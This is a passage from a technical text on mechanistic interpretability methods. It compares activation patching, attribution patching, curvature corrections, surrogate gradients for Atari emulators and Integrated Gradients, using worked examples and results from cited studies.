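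A small effect can be due to redundancy rather than self-repair. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablating the five strongest induction heads, which help a model continue text it has already seen. Across several models, this removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's advantage on repeated text, with the smallest loss in GPT-2-large. Later heads may have compensated, but many of GPT-2-large's 720 heads could also have been doing the same job already.

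Path patching partly shows how ablating some heads affects their backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares fully ablating a set of retrieval heads with removing only their direct input to selected backup heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full ablation, but the same or slightly less when only the direct input was removed. At least part of the signal that triggers the increase must therefore reach them through other components.

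### Backups and counterweights

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple systems in which ablation has no total effect. In both, y = a + b and a starts at 3. In the first, b always cancels a. In the second, b is a backup that stays at 0 unless a changes, in which case it becomes 3.

| Value of a | b as a counterweight | y | b as a backup | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
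| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing a with 0 raises b by 3 in both systems. Replacing it with the intermediate value distinguishes them, because the counterweight responds in proportion to the change, while the backup switches on completely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of its preference for the right answer. They gradually moved these neurons from their original values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later components contributed at each stage.

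In 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three points predicted the two points between them with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 68 components, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair occurs mostly because components that already opposed the signal oppose it less after the ablation.

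This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, although other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. The share of counterweights may not be typical, because the team selected components that write words related to truth and falsehood. Their account is also compatible with heads that look dormant. If a component's constant contribution of 0.3 is cancelled by an opposition of 0.3, it contributes nothing in the original run, but it contributes 0.3 once an ablation removes the signal it opposes.

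Opposition of this kind is common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers tend to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote in five of the seven model families they studied. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. Along some directions the next layer cancelled almost the whole change, like b = −a, while along others it amplified the change. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup heads.

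### Interactions inside activation patching

Interactions also affect the score of a single component, because the rest of the network is always present. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that these interactions are why noising and denoising can disagree. Noising damages one component in the original run, while denoising restores one in the modified run and scores the resulting improvement.

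An OR gate has inputs *a* = *b* = 1 in the original run and *a* = *b* = 0 in the modified run. Noising *a* (setting it to 0 in the original run) gives a score of 0, because *b* keeps the output at 1. Denoising *a* (setting it to 1 in the modified run) gives a score of 1, because restoring *a* is enough to turn the output on. For an AND gate with the same inputs, noising *a* gives 1 and denoising it gives 0.

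The difference between the noising and denoising scores is an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. If the output is a product m × r, where m comes from the component and r from the rest of the network, then the noising score minus the denoising score is the change in m times the change in r. More similar prompts make both changes smaller, so the scores get closer. If the output is a sum of one part that depends only on the component and another that depends only on the rest, the scores are identical.

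Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The modified prompts used unrelated names, none of them repeated. These are four of the results, with each head's rank in brackets:

| Head (layer.head) | Role | Denoising score | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) |
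| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) |

The name movers resemble inputs to an OR gate, since restoring one helps a lot but damaging one does little harm. The induction and S-inhibition heads resemble inputs to an AND gate, since restoring one doesn't help when the prompt contains no repeated name for the other heads to process.

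Testing groups and pairs of heads revealed relationships that neither score could show. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they may work in parallel with the name movers instead of taking over only when those fail. Another head labelled as a backup lowered the correct name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after the team ablated the name movers.

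Ablating more of the network can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads increased the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but decreased it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a simpler case in prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Ablating one early MLP layer reduced this preference by 0.374, and ablating the next layer reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions.

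Researchers may miss these problems if they test on artificial networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no difference between noising and denoising in 99 of 129 small transformers that other researchers had built to carry out known programs. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the noising and denoising scores was 0.509 when the modified prompt used unrelated names. It rose to 0.919 when the modified prompt only swapped the two names, but noising then ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, and much of what those heads detect is therefore the same in both runs.

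## Raw and surrogate gradients

Building a causal map of a large neural network can take billions of runs. One gradient calculation estimates a whole column of the map, but it measures how the output responds to very small changes, whereas the replacements in a causal map are usually large.

### Ever smaller interventions

A raw gradient is the derivative of an output with respect to a value, evaluated at the values from the actual run. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that it is the limit of a series of interventions. Each time, the experimenter adds a smaller amount to the value, reruns the system, and divides the change in the output by the amount added. These ratios approach the derivative.

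For example, suppose y = v² and v = 3 in the actual run, so y = 9.

| Value written into v | New output | Change in y divided by change in v |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 6.1 |
| 3.01 | 9.0601 | 6.01 |

The gradient is 6. To estimate the effect of a larger change, we can assume that the output keeps changing at this rate all the way to the replacement value. If the actual value is v₀ and the replacement is a, then

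effect of do(v = a) ≈ gradient × (v₀ − a).

This is a first-order estimate because it uses only the first derivative. *Matryoshka attribution* uses the same formula under the name "input-times-gradient". If an activation is a list of numbers, the researcher applies the formula to each number and adds the results.

In the example, replacing 3 with 2 has an estimated effect of 6 × 1 = 6 and an exact effect of 9 − 4 = 5. Replacing 3 with 0 has an estimated effect of 18 and an exact effect of 9. The estimate is exact for every replacement only if the output depends linearly on the value. In the sprite program, pixel 3 depends linearly on the colour c because it shows c unchanged. The gradient is therefore 1, and the estimated effect of replacing 40 with 0 is 1 × 40 = 40, which is also the exact effect.

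The first-order estimate for several replacements made together is the sum of their separate estimates, so it always predicts an interaction of zero. If y = a × b and both a and b start at 1, each gradient is 1, and the estimate is that setting both to 0 lowers y by 2. It actually lowers y by 1.

### Why one backward pass scores every value

Gradients take little compute because of the chain rule. In the small network from the first section, X determines H1, H1 determines H2, and H2 determines Y. If a tiny change in H2 changes Y by 5 times as much, and a tiny change in H1 changes H2 by twice as much, then the gradient of Y with respect to H1 is 5 × 2 = 10. A backward pass works from the output towards the input, multiplying by one local derivative at each stage. Each value's gradient reuses the gradients of the values it feeds into, so a single pass covers the whole network.

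Running the system with one intervention gives the exact effects of that change on every output, which fills one row of a causal map. A backward pass estimates the effects of every value on a single output, which fills one column. Scoring each of the Atari's 33,600 output pixels separately would therefore take 33,600 backward passes. The alternative is to combine the pixels into one number first.

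Neural networks usually have far more internal values than outputs of interest, so a backward pass, which computes the gradient of one output with respect to every internal value, is more efficient than intervening on each value separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when a language model with 70 billion parameters reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Intervening on each would take 2.7 billion runs.

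### Flat regions

A gradient can be zero even though the value matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for every larger x. At x = 2 the graph is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the first-order estimate of any replacement's effect is also 0. But replacing x with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

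Researchers call this saturation. The gradient is accurate for small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 does nothing, but it contains no information about where the flat region ends.

The estimate is also wrong when we replace x = 0 with x = 2. The gradient at x = 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is 1 × (0 − 2) = −2. The exact effect is F(0) − F(2) = 0 − 1 = −1, because F stops rising at x = 1.

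### Attribution patching

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed replacing activation patching with a first-order estimate. The method needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts to record the activations, and one backward pass on the original prompt. It estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the difference between its two activations by the gradient.

The word "attribution" distinguishes the estimate from the real intervention, and the two can differ substantially. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak relationship between the two for connections between components (R² = 0.27). When the researchers gradually changed one connection, the effect grew more slowly as the change got larger, so a straight line drawn from the starting point overestimated it. The slope of the line fitted across connections, 0.531,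 is weaker evidence of overestimation. It suggests that the estimates were about twice too large, but with so much scatter, fitting the line the other way round would give a slope of about 0.51 and suggest the opposite.

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation in attention. An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. With two tokens whose scores differ by s, the first one's weight is

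σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the modified one. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, an effect of 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is about 0.0025 × 12 = 0.03. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight w becomes large only when its score changes by about log(1/w). For a weight of 0.0025, this is a change of about 6, which is much too large for the slope at the starting point to predict the effect well.

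To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In this example, that would give the correct change of 0.995 in the weight. Recalculating the weights for all the model's heads takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

The other problem is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. In the passes that block the indirect route, the component's score is about 10, which keeps its average from being close to zero. The average is useful for deciding which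 components to examine, but it doesn't estimate the total effect.

Even with both changes, they use the scores only to decide which components to patch first, starting with the largest estimates. Patching measures a component's actual effect, so it exposes estimates that are too high, but a component with an estimate near zero may never be patched. To check for large effects missed this way, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how likely it is that any of them has a large effect.

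### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in general. A first-order estimate follows a straight line, so most of the error comes from the curvature of the true function between the two values. For a single value, the second derivative f″ measures this curvature, and the corrected estimate is

gradient × (v₀ − a) − ½ f″ × (v₀ − a)².

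For y = v² the second derivative is 2. When 0 replaces 3, the estimate becomes 18 − ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which is exact. For most functions some error remains, and it grows roughly with the cube of the distance.

The relevant curvature is that of everything between the component and the output. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

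They tested the full correction against real patching. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. For the last column, they split the change into five equal steps and recalculated the gradient and curvature at each step.

| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
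| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a later year | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The correction works well on some tasks but barely helps with factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error because the activations differ so much between the two prompts that the curvature at the start is a poor guide to the rest of the path.

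Taking several steps can help when F saturates. At x = 2, the second derivative of F is also 0, so a single correction changes nothing. Suppose we instead go from x = 2 down to 0 in five steps of 0.4. The steps start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, where the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying each slope by 0.4 and adding the results gives an estimate of 0.8, close to the exact effect of 1. Integrated Gradients also deals with saturation by taking gradients along a path.

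One backward pass gives a first-order estimate for every component, but correcting the estimate for a single component takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Patching that component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so for a single replacement value the correction seems to take more compute than the measurement it approximates. Zhang and Wang reduce the compute by correcting only components whose curvature term is large compared with the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, this test flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

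In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the same two researchers and a colleague (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) later used real interventions to make the correction. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so they patch a small, varied sample of components, find the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

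With 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the team instead applied the median error of the largest estimates to the rest, the error rose in eight of nine tests.

They also used errors from earlier prompts to correct the estimate of a component's average effect on new ones. This cut the error by 75% to 79% for factual prompts, but raised it by 52% for one model on the task of choosing a name. They think this may be because they had measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large.

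### Programs with no useful gradient

Programs are harder to differentiate than neural networks because most program operations are discrete. To give the sprite program a gradient, we have to extend it to real numbers. We let x take any real value and have the drawing rule round it to the nearest column. The program adds 1 to x if the joystick value j is above 0.5. When x is a whole number and j is 0 or 1, the program behaves exactly as before.

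With the joystick at rest and the screen read after one step, the results for pixel 3 are:

| Intervention | Gradient of pixel 3 | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| j = 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| u = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is exact for the colour, but it gives the column and the joystick the same score as the unused byte. Moving x from 3 to 3.1 doesn't change the picture, because 3.1 rounds to 3. Pushing the joystick a tenth of the way doesn't reach the threshold.

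Taking more steps doesn't help here, although it did for F. Between any two columns, the gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so adding up gradients along the way would give 0 however small the steps were.

### Surrogate gradients in the Atari emulators

A surrogate gradient is the derivative of a smooth function that stands in for a discrete one. Maier and colleagues used several substitutions to build emulators that produce surrogate gradients while still matching the reference emulator, XITARI, bit for bit in memory and on screen.

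One concerns reading memory. An emulator normally looks up the byte at an address. Maier and colleagues write the same operation as a sum over all of memory, in which the byte at the chosen address has a weight of 1 and every other byte has a weight of 0. If memory holds 7, 40, 0 and 9, reading the second byte gives

0 × 7 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 9 = 40.

The list of weights is called "one-hot" because only one of them is 1. The derivative of the result is 1 for the byte the program read and 0 for the others. This derivative is exact and identifies which byte a pixel's colour came from, but it gives no derivative for the address itself.

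Branches need an actual approximation. The processor decides whether to jump by testing a flag, which is 0 or 1. Maier and colleagues replace the sudden switch with the S-shaped curve σ, made steeper or shallower by a sharpness α. Applied to the sprite program's joystick, the hard and soft versions of the rule are

hard = 1 if j > 0.5, otherwise 0

soft = σ(α(2j − 1)).

With α = 6 and the joystick at rest, the soft value is 0.0025 instead of 0. A program that used soft values directly would accumulate errors. An Atari branch can jump up to 127 bytes, so with α = 6 the soft address would be wrong by at most 127 × 0.0025 = 0.3. Rounding would remove that error. With α = 5 the error could reach 0.85, which is enough to send the processor to the wrong instruction. When Maier and colleagues ran Space Invaders this way with α = 5, it departed from the correct path after 1,216 instructions.

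A "straight-through estimator" avoids the problem. It combines the two versions as

soft + stopgradient(hard − soft),

where "stopgradient" tells the software to treat the part in brackets as a constant when it calculates derivatives. In the forward direction, the soft values cancel and leave the hard one: 0.0025 + (0 − 0.0025) = 0. In the backward direction, the bracket contributes nothing, so the derivative is that of the soft version. The program therefore runs exactly as the original does, while its gradient belongs to the substitute.

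Maier and colleagues prove that the forward values are exact for any choice of sharpness. The gradient is a different matter, as the sprite program's joystick shows:

| Sharpness α | Soft value at j = 0 | Derivative at j = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000008 |

Pushing the joystick changes the hard value by exactly 1 in all three cases, but the derivative varies more than a millionfold, although the program is the same. As the soft curve gets closer to the true switch, its gradient at j = 0 gets closer to the true gradient, which is zero. The researcher therefore has to choose a soft curve that differs enough from the switch for its gradient to be informative.

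Many other decisions in the console don't need a soft version. When several objects overlap at a pixel, for example, the drawing chip selects one to supply the colour. The emulator records which object the chip selected and passes the gradient back to that object's colour. This works for any value the console copies or combines, like c in the sprite program. It doesn't work for a position such as x, which determines where something appears rather than what it looks like.

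### The Space Invaders test

Maier and colleagues tested this on Space Invaders, 35 seconds after the console started. The plain gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero because the signal passes through the position of the player's cannon.

They then replaced the rule for placing the cannon with a bilinear sampler, which treats a position between two columns as a mixture of both. A cannon a quarter of the way from one column to the next would appear at 75% strength in the first and 25% in the second. With this sampler, all of the gradient for the "right" direction fell on the cannon, along the edges that change when it moves.

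They also asked which joystick direction would move the cannon right. The surrogate gradient was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left, and 0 for up and down, which matches the game's controls. The plain gradient was 0 for all four directions.

This is a limited success for the sampler. Maier and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they checked the directions and signs of the gradients, not their sizes. They applied the sampler to the cannon's position because they already knew that the joystick acted through it. In an unfamiliar program, a researcher wouldn't know which positions needed the sampler, and a gradient of zero could mean either that a value has no effect or that its effect passes through a step with no substitute.

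### Testing the repair on the sprite program

The sprite program can show whether a sampler also gets the sizes right. With the same kind of sampler, pixel 4 becomes

pixel 4 = c × max(0, 1 − |x − 4|),

and the other pixels follow the same pattern. At whole-number columns, the picture is unchanged. When x is 3, pixel 4 is 0, and as x moves towards 4, the pixel brightens steadily to 40.

The slope at x = 3 depends on the direction. Pixel 4 rises by 40 for each column moved to the right but stays dark for moves to the left, where the slope is therefore 0. Software that calculates gradients automatically returns only one value at such a corner. The estimates in the next table use the slope for the direction of the move, which is more generous to the gradient method. The screen is read immediately after the write, and each cell gives the estimated effect followed by the exact one.

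| Replacement for x | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 40, 40 | −40, −40 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | 80, 40 | −80, 0 | 0, −40 |
| 0 | 120, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The estimates are exact for a move of one column. For a move of two columns to the right, the slope predicts that pixel 4 will rise by 80, twice the sprite's brightness. But the sprite passes over pixel 4, leaving it dark, and lands on pixel 5. The estimate for pixel 5 is 0 because the sampler mixes only neighbouring columns.

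A wider sampler reaches further but is less accurate nearby. Suppose the backward calculation divides the distance by 2 in each pixel's formula, so that pixel 5 becomes c × max(0, 1 − |x − 5|/2), while a straight-through estimator keeps the picture itself exact. The slope of pixel 5 at x = 3 is now 20, and the estimate for a move of two columns is correctly −40. But for a move of one column, the estimate is −20 for both pixel 4 and pixel 5, when the exact effects are −40 and 0.

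The joystick's score combines two substitutes. With α = 6 for the branch and the original sampler, the gradient of pixel 4 with respect to j is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2. Pushing the joystick therefore has an estimated effect of −1.2 on pixel 4, while the exact effect is −40. The estimate has the right sign but is too small by a factor of about 34. We could fix the size by replacing the branch with a straight line from 0 at j = 0 to 1 at j = 1, which has a slope of 1. But to draw that line we'd have to know what happens at both ends, so we would already know the effect we were trying to estimate.

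### Changing the backward pass of a language model

Surrogate gradients can also help where a true gradient exists but estimates causal effects poorly. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses them to modify attribution patching. Li and Subramani describe the method as calculating gradients through a replacement model with the same forward pass as the original but a different backward pass.

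For example, many language models use an activation function called GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP's backward pass treats Φ(x) as a constant. At x = 1, GELU gives 0.84, its true slope is 1.08, and RelP's substitute slope is 0.84.

| Replacement for x = 1 | Estimate from the true slope | Estimate from RelP's slope | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
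| 2 | −1.08 | −0.84 | −1.11 |

RelP uses the slope of a straight line from zero to the actual point, so its estimate is exact when the replacement is zero. The true slope gives a closer estimate when the replacement is 2.

The method performs very well in some tests. Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in which of two people gave something to the other. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The replacements came from the other prompt in each pair and were not generally zero, so the exactness at zero can't fully explain this result.

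RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so its scores leave out any effect that depends on a change in where the model attends. This omission may often be small. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect of patching a model's whole internal state. But RelP would give a score near zero to a component that works mainly by redirecting attention. Recalculating the weights, as Kramár and colleagues do, would be better for such a component.

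A more general objection to altered backward rules is that they can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for the family of methods from which RelP takes its rules. True gradients with respect to the inputs are the same in both networks, because they depend only on the function and not on how the network computes it. Interventions on the inputs also have the same effects in both networks, so if the scores differ, at least one set must misrepresent those effects.

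## Integrated Gradients

Raw gradients miss saturated effects because they measure the slope only at the actual values. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the slope along the path from a baseline to the actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in the same 2017 paper that gave the saturation example. When only one value differs from the baseline, its IG score equals the effect of resetting it to the baseline. Usually several values differ, and their scores can then be very different from the effects of changing them one at a time.

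### The formula

Let F be the output as a function of the system's values, v the list of actual values and v′ the baseline. The score of value i is

IGᵢ = (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂vᵢ (v′ + λ(v − v′)) dλ.

Here λ is the fraction of the path covered. All the values move together, so at λ = 0.5 each one is halfway between its baseline and its actual value.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

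IGᵢ ≈ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂vᵢ (v′ + (k/m)(v − v′)), for k = 1 to m.

Each step takes one gradient calculation, which covers every value at once. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

The function F(v) = 1 − max(0, 1 − v) has a slope of 1 below v = 1 and saturates above it, where the slope is 0. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of v = 2, the average slope is 0.5, so the Integrated Gradients score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is the exact effect of replacing 2 with 0, whereas the raw gradient at v = 2 is 0. Approximating the integral with a sum gives a score of 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.99 with 101.

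### Completeness

IG scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the actual values:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(v) − F(v′).

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. If g(λ) is the output at point λ on the path, the slope of g is the sum of (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂vᵢ over all the values. Adding up this slope from λ = 0 to λ = 1 gives the total of the IG scores, and it also gives g(1) − g(0), the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to this change and taking more steps if they don't.

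The proof works only if the output is continuous along the path. Corners don't matter if the path only crosses them, because single points contribute nothing to an integral. The proof therefore covers networks made of the usual smooth or piecewise linear functions. But if the output jumps, as it does when the sprite program rounds x to a column, the scores don't include the jump.

### When a score equals an exact effect

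Suppose that only value i differs from its baseline. For every other value j, the factor vⱼ − v′ⱼ is 0, so its score is 0. By completeness, value i must receive the whole change, F(v) − F(v′). But here v′ is just v with value i replaced by v′ᵢ, so

IGᵢ = F(v) − F(v′) = exact effect of do(vᵢ = v′ᵢ).

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone isn't enough. The path must also hold fixed any value that is the same in the baseline and the actual state. Suppose the output is p × q, the actual values are p = q = 1, and the baseline is p = 0, q = 1. A path could lower q to 0, raise p to 1, and then raise q back to 1. The output would change only while q was rising, so q would get a score of 1 and p would get 0, even though only p differs from its baseline.

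IG also equals the exact effect when the output is a sum of separate functions of each value, because each value's gradient then doesn't depend on the others. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that when a function depends on only one value, any complete method that always gives unused values a score of zero must give the same answer as IG.

The joystick in the sprite program shows how much averaging can help. With the smooth substitutes from the previous section and α = 6, the raw gradient estimated the effect of pushing the joystick on pixel 4 as −1.2, when the exact effect was −40. In the smooth version, pixel 4 is 0.1 with the joystick at rest and 39.9 with it pushed, so IG with j = 1 as the baseline gives 0.1 − 39.9 = −39.8. The remaining error of 0.2 comes from smoothing the branch.

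However, IG doesn't save any work here, because an experimenter who can run the program with j = 1 can read the exact effect from that run without calculating gradients. IG saves work only when it scores many values along the same path, and then its scores are no longer guaranteed to match the effects of single interventions.

### Sharing a joint effect between colour and position

When several values differ from the baseline, IG divides their joint effect among them. We can picture the path as a long series of tiny interventions that move each value in turn a small part of the way from its baseline to its actual value. A value's score is the sum of the output changes from its own moves. Most of these moves happen while the other values are also partway between their baselines and their actual values.

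Our example is pixel 3 of the sprite program at the start, with x = 3 and c = 40. The baseline is x = 0 and c = 0, so x = 3λ and c = 40λ along the path. We read the screen immediately after setting the values.

If the drawing rule rounds x to the nearest column, the sprite reaches pixel 3 when x = 2.5, at λ = 5/6. Before that, c has no effect on the pixel, and afterwards the pixel shows c, so its gradient with respect to c is 1. The average gradient over the path is 1/6, which gives c a score of 40/6 = 6.67. The score of x is 0. The pixel changes by 40, and the missing 33.33 is its jump at λ = 5/6, when the sprite reaches it with a colour of 33.33.

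The smooth form of the pixel, c × max(0, 1 − |x − 3|), removes the jump. The pixel brightens gradually during the last third of the path, as x goes from 2 to 3. The gradient for c rises from 0 to 1 over this third, so it averages 1/6 over the whole path and the score is again 6.67. The gradient for x is 0 until the last third, where it equals c and rises from 26.67 to 40. It averages 11.11 over the whole path, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives a score of 33.33.

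| Measure | c | x | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of replacing one value | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| IG with rounding | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| IG with the smooth form | 6.67 | 33.33 | 40 |

Replacing both values also has an effect of 40, so the smooth scores add up correctly. But if you read each score as the effect of replacing that value alone, you would conclude that the colour matters much less than the position, even though replacing either with 0 turns the pixel off.

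IG can also give nonzero scores where no replacement with baseline values has an effect. Pixel 1 is dark at the start and stays dark if we set x to 0, c to 0, or both. But the sprite passes over it along the path. With the same kind of smooth form for pixel 1, c scores 13.33 and x scores −13.33. These scores correctly describe the path, but the sprite was not in column 1 in any of the runs we compared.

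### The gates

IG needs smooth versions of the logic gates. The formulas below agree with the gates whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. The actual values are a = b = 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. Since a and b play the same role, each score applies to both.

| Gate | Smooth form | Exact single effect | Raw gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | a + b − ab | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | ab | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
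| XOR | a + b − 2ab | −1 | −1 | 0 |

For OR, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which falls from 1 to 0 along the path and averages 0.5. For AND, it is b, which rises from 0 to 1. For XOR, it is 1 − 2b, which falls from 1 to −1, so it averages 0.

IG therefore detects the redundancy in OR that single interventions miss, but misses the dependence in XOR that they detect. The raw gradient matches the single interventions here because each formula is linear in each input separately. For these three formulas, the IG score is the exact single effect plus half the interaction. For example, XOR has a single effect of −1 and an interaction of 2, so its IG score is −1 + 1 = 0.

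The IG scores don't depend on these specific formulas. Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG gives two inputs equal scores if the function treats them alike, their values are equal and their baselines are equal. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in the output, which is 1 for OR and AND and 0 for XOR. Any symmetric smooth form therefore gives each input a score of 0.5 for OR and AND, and 0 for XOR.

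These are also the Shapley values for the three gates, so IG scores, like Shapley values, can't distinguish the backups in OR from the partners in AND.

The XOR gradient changes sign along the path, which shows that the output depends on the input. Averaging hides this, so it's worth plotting the gradients along the path as well as reporting their average. Another baseline would also reveal the dependence. With a = 0 and b = 1 as the baseline, only a differs between the baseline and the input, and its score is −1, the exact effect of changing it.

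### Choosing the baseline

The baseline has a similar role to the replacement value in an intervention, and it can change the scores even when the replacement value makes no difference. In the sprite program, moving the sprite from column 3 to any other column has the same effect of 40 on pixel 3. The IG scores from the smooth form depend on which column the baseline uses, with c = 0 in every baseline:

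| Baseline column | Score of c | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 0 | 6.67 | 33.33 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 |

The screen is completely dark at all five baselines. Moving the baseline further from column 3 gives x a larger share of the attribution because the colour has risen closer to 40 by the time the sprite arrives.

In the row for column 3, x scores 0 because it already equals its baseline. Researchers often use a black image as the baseline for pictures, so every black pixel also scores 0. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network recognising a blackbird, whose black feathers score 0 even though the network may rely on them.

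Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal. Otherwise, tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring the network's score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the altered microscope picture. For text, they use a list of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation, although this isn't a valid input to the network.

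One alternative is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline. This prevents black pixels from always scoring 0, but each score then combines two different comparisons, one with black and one with white. Another alternative, called expected gradients, averages over baselines taken from the training data, much as resampling averages over replacement values from other runs. These baselines are realistic, but the points between them and the input may not be. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between columns x = 0 and x = 3 is x = 1.5, which isn't a column.

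### Choosing the path

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the actual values. In the sprite program, we could first raise the colour from 0 to 40 and then move the sprite from column 0 to column 3. Pixel 3 would change only during the move, so x would get the whole 40. If we moved the sprite first, c would get the whole 40. Averaging the attributions from these two orders gives the Shapley values, which are 20 each for x and c.

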